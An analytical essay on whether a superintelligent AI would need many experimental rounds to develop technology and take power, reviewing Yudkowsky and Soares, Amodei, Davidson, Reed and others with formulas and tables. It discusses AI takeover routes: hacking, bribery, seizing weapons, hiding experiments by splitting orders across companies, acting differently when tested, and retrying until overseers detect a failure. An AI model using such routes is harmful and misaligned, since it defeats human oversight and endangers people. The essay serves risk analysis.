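An AI might not need any new technology to become powerful. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, argues that it could learn a great deal from existing material. Chess players spend more time studying published games than playing. They guess a grandmaster's next move in a game, then look it up. An AI could similarly test its predictions of human behaviour against recorded conversations and videos. Software security and mathematics also require little contact with the physical world. Physics probably needs new experiments, but the AI could leave it for later.

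With those skills, an AI could break into computers, earn money, persuade or bribe people, and take control of weapons that armies already own. It would still depend on people to run power stations and factories, so it might eventually want better robots. But if it were in control by then, it could develop them openly and take as long as it liked. So the premise that an AI would need new technology is probably the weakest.

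In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) doubts that an AI could learn such skills inside a data centre. Most writing about a task describes it rather than recording someone doing it. For instance, there is plenty of online strategy advice for the card game Dominion, and the language model Claude writes good advice too, but it isn't a great player. Simulated practice doesn't solve the problem, because an AI that has never dealt with real voters can't tell whether its simulated voters behave like them.

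Reed's objection applies much less to hacking, where an attack either gets into the computer or doesn't. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) likewise describes rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and a growing gap between those and open-ended tasks. Winning people over is one of the open-ended tasks, but Reed expects AI to acquire such skills once companies use it throughout the economy, which they are already trying to do. The need for practice therefore limits a confined AI more than one that millions of people talk to.

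### Choosing an easier project

If the AI does need something new, the number of trials depends on what it chooses to build. Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, writes that good engineers succeed partly because they recognise which projects are easy enough to be possible. An aerospace engineer won't agree to make a contagious virus that stops ageing, because nobody has a good enough theory of how it would work. An AI could be just as selective. If several technologies would serve its purpose, it could pick the one that needs the fewest trials.

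Amodei gives a reason to think that some important technologies are closer than they look. He estimates that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of the progress in biology, and the same few researchers often make several of these discoveries. He takes this as a sign that skill matters more than long trial and error. His main example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which comes from a bacterial immune system. He says scientists had known about this system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes.

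The history of CRISPR only partly supports him. In 1987 Japanese researchers found repeated sequences in bacterial DNA, but nobody knew what they were for. In 2005 researchers noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, which they could see only because others had by then sequenced many viruses and bacteria. An experiment in 2007 confirmed that the system protects bacteria from infection, and in 2011 another team found a missing component that the editing tool needs. A brilliant biologist in 1990 might have guessed the purpose of the repeats, but would still have had to do several experiments, one after another.

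### Yudkowsky and Soares's case

In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even a superintelligence would sometimes have to wait for results. They think it would wait much less than people do, because it could use extra thinking to replace, combine or speed up experiments.

The simplest way to find an answer is to think harder about old data, which may already contain it. If the data aren't enough, a designer can look for a quicker test that is just as reliable. Some AIs have also learned to control robots purely in simulation.

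Many quick, unreliable tests can also replace a slow, reliable one. Suppose a test gives the right answer 70% of the time. If a laboratory runs it 15 times at once and accepts the majority result, it will be right 95% of the time. This works only if the errors are independent. If the test uses mice and the drug affects people differently, all 15 results may be wrong for the same reason, and using more mice would make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

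Another method is to combine several questions in one experiment, though its results are hard to interpret. For example, suppose one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. A chemist could test a mixture of half of them, then a mixture of half of those that might still be contaminated, and so on, which takes ten rounds. Alternatively, the chemist could give each sample a ten-digit binary number and make ten mixtures at the start. The first mixture contains every sample whose number has a 1 as its first digit, the second contains every sample with a 1 as its second, and so on. The positive tests show which digits of the contaminated sample's number are 1, and the rest are 0. Both methods take ten tests, but the second needs only one round.

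A designer can also build better tools for experiments. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that instead of asking a laboratory for many drugs, an AI could order one bacterium with the genes to produce them all. They also imagine a bacterium that responds to radio signals, so that the AI could control it without waiting for people to carry out instructions. This is their most speculative suggestion, because developing such a bacterium would first take its own rounds of experiments.

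Finally, a designer who can't find out which theory is right can build something that works either way. In 1977, the satellite that tested Einstein's theory for GPS had a clock with a correction that engineers could switch on from the ground. They left it off for about 20 days. The clock ran fast by about 38 microseconds a day, very close to the theory's prediction, so they switched the correction on. Yudkowsky and Soares say instead that GPS satellites had two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory and one that didn't.

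One switch was enough because the engineers had only one unanswered yes-or-no question. Ten such questions have 2^10 = 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so a device that works for the ten most likely combinations may still fail. The method is still practical if each question can have its own switch, or if one large margin covers many of them, but it is much less useful when nobody has thought of the right question.

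### Einstein and the Human Genome Project

Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to illustrate how much a good thinker can learn from old data. They say eight years passed before anyone tested the theory on new observations. In May 1919, British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found that the Sun's gravity had bent the starlight. But the wait didn't delay any real progress, because the theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit.

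Einstein's work on Mercury's orbit is a good example of what thinking can do. Astronomers had known since 1859 that the orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century faster than Newton's theory allows. In November 1915, Einstein calculated the same amount using general relativity. Two years earlier, he and Michele Besso had tried the calculation with an unfinished version of the theory and got only 18, so the old data could also show that a theory was wrong.

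The eight years are misleading, though, because they start in 1911, when Einstein predicted only half the correct bending. He published the correct figure in November 1915, three and a half years before the eclipse. A German expedition went to Crimea in 1914 to measure the bending, but the First World War broke out and Russia interned the astronomers. If they had succeeded, they would have found the prediction wrong by a factor of two. Einstein found the error himself by thinking further, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares even better than the case they describe.

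Still, Einstein could draw on about two centuries of careful observations of Mercury, while Los Alamos had no such record for reactor-made plutonium. He also didn't have to build anything, so he faced no mechanical failures such as stuck valves or broken pipes. Yudkowsky and Soares correctly add that clocks on satellites could have tested general relativity in less than a day, but neither satellites nor atomic clocks existed in 1915. Einstein's insight also failed him later, when he spent about thirty years looking unsuccessfully for a theory that would unite gravity with electromagnetism.

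Yudkowsky and Soares use the Human Genome Project as an example of researchers who kept finding ways round delays. The project set out in 1990 to read the sequence of human DNA in 15 years for 3 billion dollars, and finished two years early and 300 million dollars under budget. The laboratories produced most of a rough draft between early 1999 and June 2000, then spent nearly three years filling gaps and correcting mistakes. Yudkowsky and Soares say that most of the work took place in the last two years, with better methods and equipment. That date is too late, but they are right that most of the reading was done in a small part of the time.

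The Human Genome Project is weaker evidence that intelligence reduces the number of successive rounds. Laboratories can read different stretches of DNA at the same time, because the result for one rarely affects how they read the next. The project therefore benefited greatly from faster machines and from having more of them. Competition from a private company, Celera, also pushed the project to move faster. The 2003 sequence left out about 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time couldn't handle. Researchers completed those parts only in 2022, with instruments that could read much longer pieces of DNA.

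### Diminishing returns to intelligence

Amodei expects an enormous acceleration, but a smaller one than Yudkowsky and Soares expect. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He repeats this definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. To estimate what the copies could achieve, he borrows an idea from economics. More intelligence helps less and less when something else is in short supply, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from hiring more pilots.

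Amodei lists five things that may be in short supply or set limits:

| Limit | Amodei's example |
|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at a fixed speed |
| Data | Particle physicists have many theories but too few measurements to choose between them |
| Unpredictability | Nobody can predict the motion of three bodies in orbit far ahead |
| Human constraints | Laws require clinical trials |
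| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light |

Some of these limits weaken over time. An AI could design a better particle accelerator, or a test on cells that replaces a test on animals. Amodei therefore predicts that biologists will make 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. But he is very sceptical that they could make 100 years of progress in one, because too many experiments and new instruments would have to work the first time. He thinks researchers will always need to repeat some experiments to learn things they can't deduce.

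Amodei's figures imply that biology would advance 5 to 20 times as fast. This is compatible with the example of drug development, where finding molecules instantly would make a project only 1.4 times as fast. A field that runs ten times as many projects at once can make ten times as many discoveries a year without finishing any single one sooner. Amodei relies heavily on running projects in parallel, since he believes that most major discoveries in biology don't depend on one another. The total number of discoveries matters most for patients, but an AI that needs one particular technology has to wait for that one project to finish.

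Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect much slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. People first invent a method, then build products with it, and then firms learn to use the products. Each stage can only happen so fast. They reject the idea of a sudden leap to superintelligence, which they consider incoherent as people usually describe it.

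In November 2026 they and Rishi Bommasani announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. Kapoor and colleagues now say they expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still think that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how soon society feels the effects. They criticise those who predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases, and also those who reply only that clinical trials take years. They think the analysis should begin with finding a bottleneck, and that the next step is to ask whether simulations or different regulations could make trials faster.

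They cite Amodei's prediction of a compressed century as an example of the first mistake. This is a little unfair, because he discusses clinical trials at length and proposes ways to speed them up. They and Amodei actually disagree about how quickly institutions can change.

The argument is stronger for beneficial uses of AI than for an AI that has turned against people. A company can't sell a drug without approval, and hospitals take time to adopt it. An AI that ignored the law would need neither approval nor customers. It would face only the physical delays, such as waiting for cells to grow.

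### Trading thinking for experiments

Economists have a formula for how well one input can replace another, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

*Y* = (½ × *K*^*ρ* + ½ × *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

In research, *Y* is the speed of progress, *K* the resources for experiments and *L* the amount of thinking, and all three equal 1 today. The number *ρ* measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. If *ρ* is negative, *L*^*ρ* shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and the speed of progress approaches a limit of 2^(−1/*ρ*) while *K* stays at 1. As *ρ* approaches zero, the formula approaches √(*K* × *L*), which has no upper limit.

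| *ρ* | Speed with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With 10,000 times | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.5 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 4 |
| −0.2 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| Close to 0 | 3.2 | 10 | 100 | None |

With *ρ* = −1, the formula is Amdahl's law for a project that is half thinking and half testing, so thinking faster saves only thinking time. With a higher *ρ*, extra thinking also replaces some of the testing. In this model, the dispute about whether intelligence can remove rounds is therefore about how far *ρ* is above −1.

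In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) uses the formula to ask how quickly AI could improve its own software if the supply of computer chips stayed fixed. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so a shortage might slow them down however clever they are. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of *ρ* range from −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had cited an estimate for American manufacturing that corresponds to a *ρ* of about −0.4, which would limit progress to roughly six times today's speed.

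Davidson thinks the true value for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. The economic studies mostly measured what happens when a factory has somewhat more workers, not far more intelligent ones. They covered changes of about a factor of two, so they are weak evidence about a factor of 10,000. Long-run estimates tend to be higher, because organisations find better ways to use extra labour when they have time to reorganise. And when AI software becomes more efficient, researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. Even so, he puts the chance of a very rapid software-only acceleration at 10 to 40%.

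A commenter objected that the formula gives absurd results if one changes the starting point. In a world with today's chips but only one AI researcher, Bob, who thinks ten times as slowly as a normal person, the formula would imply that even billions of superintelligent researchers could make progress only a few times as fast as Bob. Today's researchers are already far more than a few times as fast as Bob, so one can't simply assume that today's mix of thinking and experiments is a natural starting point.

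Some of this carries over to physical trials. Engineers might also pursue several technologies and keep the one that needs the fewest experiments. Bob's case suggests that today's number of physical trials isn't fixed, because people chose it when thinking took a lot of human time. But better software doesn't make cells divide faster or shorten a one-year drug trial. Small experiments can mislead too, as the Shuttle's engineers found when they relied on a model that ignited too gently. An AI could reorganise its use of chips within days, but building a new laboratory takes months. For projects that need physical trials, *ρ* is therefore probably lower than Davidson's estimate for software.

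The formula also treats experiments only as a quantity, so it implies that doubling *K* always helps, even when each test has to wait for the previous one.

### Forty rounds

For a project of this kind, it is easier to count the rounds. Suppose a new device takes 40 successive rounds, each with two weeks of design and six weeks of building and testing:

| Change | Calculation | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
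| None | 40 × (2 + 6) | 320 |
| Instant design | 40 × 6 | 240 |
| Instant design and half the rounds | 20 × 6 | 120 |

The project shrinks from just over six years to about two years and four months. Instant design saves 80 weeks, and halving the rounds saves another 120. To finish within a year, the designer would have to remove 32 of the 40 rounds. If it could cut each test to three weeks, 17 rounds would fit within the year.

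Better tools might save more time. Suppose the AI first spends ten six-week rounds developing a way to do each test in one week. That takes 60 weeks, but the 40 rounds of the main project then take only 40 weeks, for a total of 100. This is faster than halving the number of rounds, even though the AI runs more of them. Developing the faster test saves time on any project with more than 12 rounds.

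Tests can often be shortened because a round usually takes much longer today than its natural minimum. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes, but researchers may wait weeks for supplies, a free machine or a colleague to return from holiday. The development of COVID-19 vaccines showed that people can remove much of this waiting when they are determined to. But testing the effects of a year of treatment still takes at least a year. The premise about minimum durations is therefore true, but the minimum may be minutes or years, depending on the project.

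We can't tell from the savings researchers have measured so far how many rounds a superintelligence would need. The median algorithm in a self-driving laboratory cut the number of experiments by a factor of six, but that factor doesn't measure the savings in rounds. If a designer cut rounds by the same factor, it would need about seven and finish in 42 weeks.

### Hiding and delegating experiments

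Some projects are hard to hide. Everyone can see a large rocket launch, and a plant like Hanford needs land, electricity and thousands of workers. A small biology laboratory is much easier to hide.

An AI may not have to hide its experiments, though, because people will pay to test a technology they want. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks have already let GPT-5 design tens of thousands of mixtures for robots to test, and Amodei assumes that powerful AI will routinely order materials and direct experiments. An AI could pursue its own purpose alongside an approved project, or divide the work between several companies so that none of them sees the whole plan. This is a serious weakness in the argument, because people could watch every round of tests without realising what the tests were for. They would still have chances to find out, since each extra order and laboratory creates records that an inspector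 could check.

Running experiments in parallel helps even if each design has to be tested in successive rounds. The AI could develop ten different designs at once. If each has a 10% chance of working and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. The project takes no longer than a single design would, but it needs ten times as much equipment, which gives other people ten times as much to notice.

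### Projects that allow only one try

People who build powerful AI may also have to get something right the first time. Yudkowsky compares the task to launching a space probe, because engineers can't reach a probe to repair it after launch.

His first example is Viking 1, which landed on Mars in 1976. Its designers had prepared for unexpected faults by letting engineers on Earth update its software by radio. In November 1982, engineers sent an update to make the ageing battery last longer, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna at Earth. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers could not correct the mistake, and NASA never regained contact.

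NASA launched Mars Observer in September 1992 at a cost of 813 million dollars, and lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit round Mars. Investigators couldn't be certain why, but the most likely explanation is that small amounts of fuel and oxidiser leaked past valves during the 11-month flight, collected in the pipes, and exploded when the engine system started up. NASA had test chambers, experience of earlier probes and an excellent understanding of the physics, but no ground test had reproduced 11 months in space.

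Both examples illustrate the danger, but they also show that one-try projects can succeed. Viking 1 succeeded on its first attempt and worked on the surface for six years, though NASA had planned for only 90 days. NASA partly made up for the loss of Mars Observer by sending copies of most of its instruments to Mars on a later probe. Yudkowsky acknowledges that losing a probe doesn't endanger humanity, but he argues that losing control of a superintelligence would, and that nobody would be left to try again.

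Inexperienced teams do much worse than NASA did with Viking. A former aerospace engineer commenting on the essay says that about half of the CubeSats (very small, cheap satellites) launched up to about 2009 never made contact or failed within days. The failure rate later fell to about 20%, which the engineer attributes mainly to serious companies launching many copies of the same satellite and to components that had already flown on other satellites.

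Several researchers had already responded to the idea of a single decisive try, which Yudkowsky had also put forward in 2022. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, agreed that there would be such a try but said Yudkowsky often blurred this with the separate claim that people can't learn anything useful beforehand. Christiano expected to learn a lot from ordinary trial and error with weaker AIs. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, similarly argued that people can still learn from failures that don't destroy them, such as catching an AI trying to seize power. Sam Marks, another safety researcher, argued that AIs may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to practise.

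In the 2026 essay, Yudkowsky says he never denied any of this. His example is France, which used what it learned in the First World War to build a chain of forts called the Maginot Line. In 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, which the forts didn't cover, and France fell before it could apply the new lesson. Yudkowsky argues that tests on a weak AI similarly can't show whether a powerful one can be trusted, because the weak AI knows it can't win. He compares this to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

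Marks replied that this leaves the main question open. Everyone in the exchange accepts that people can learn something from weaker AIs and that a sufficiently bad failure would be final. They disagree about how much of what people learn will still apply to a much stronger AI, and examples from space and war can't settle that. Marks's criticism seems right, because in engineering history earlier tests were sometimes enough and sometimes not. The component tests at Los Alamos prepared the scientists well enough for Trinity, while the tests of Apollo's igniter pipe missed the one condition that mattered.

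Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested separating how critical a try is, meaning how unacceptable failure would be, from how much of a first try it is, meaning how much it differs from everything before. Realistic tests can make a critical try less of a first, while monitoring and other safeguards can make it less critical. But an AI, unlike a rocket, might recognize that it is being tested and behave differently.

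Kokotajlo also expects several critical tries, as each generation of AI builds the next. If a company had a two-thirds chance of getting each one right, its chance of getting two right in a row would be 44%. He puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90% if companies keep to their current plans to race one another.

### The AI's own first attempts

An AI that tried to seize power would also be doing so for the first time. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that both sides in a war have only one try, and that Germany's plan to go around the Maginot Line worked. So the difficulty of a first try doesn't by itself show which side will fail.

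Another commenter observed that a single contest helps the weaker side. A player who wins 70% of single games would win 84% of best-of-five matches. In *AI 2027*, a scenario Kokotajlo co-wrote, a deceptive AI called Agent-4 is caught on its first critical try. If it had been given a second try and remembered the first, it would have been harder to catch.

Reed makes the broadest claim that first attempts would be hard for an AI too. Reed spends weeks planning for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours, and finds the plans almost useless within five minutes. Reed expects that an AI that had improved itself in a data centre would have much the same experience when it first tried to carry out its plans in the outside world. One player's failed plans are weak evidence about a superintelligence, but the underlying point is sounder, because the AI couldn't have tested other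 people's reactions in private.

Sotala agrees that no AI could make a plan that covers every possibility, but thinks it might not need one. A chess expert can't work out a whole game in advance either, and wins by responding better as the game develops. If an AI learned faster than its opponents, it could correct its mistakes before they took advantage of them. This wouldn't help if the AI's first serious mistake led someone to switch it off.

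How much the AI can learn from failure therefore depends on whether anyone notices. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and people detect a failed attempt with probability *d* and stop the AI for good. If they don't detect it, the AI tries again. Its overall chance of success, *S*, is then *p* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*S*, which gives

*S* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

If an AI has a 10% chance of success per attempt and can keep trying until people detect a failure, it succeeds 10% of the time when they detect every failure, 18% when they detect half, and 53% when they detect a tenth. An AI that learned from its failures would succeed more often. It could try again after a laboratory experiment failed unnoticed, but a failed attempt to take over a company's computers could prevent it from making another attempt.

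An AI that helps build a more capable model faces the same problem as its makers. The new model might not share its aims, and the AI may have trouble controlling it. Kokotajlo describes war games in which slightly superhuman AIs told the heads of their companies that they couldn't reliably align the next generation and needed more time. The people playing the company heads refused because they feared competitors would overtake them.
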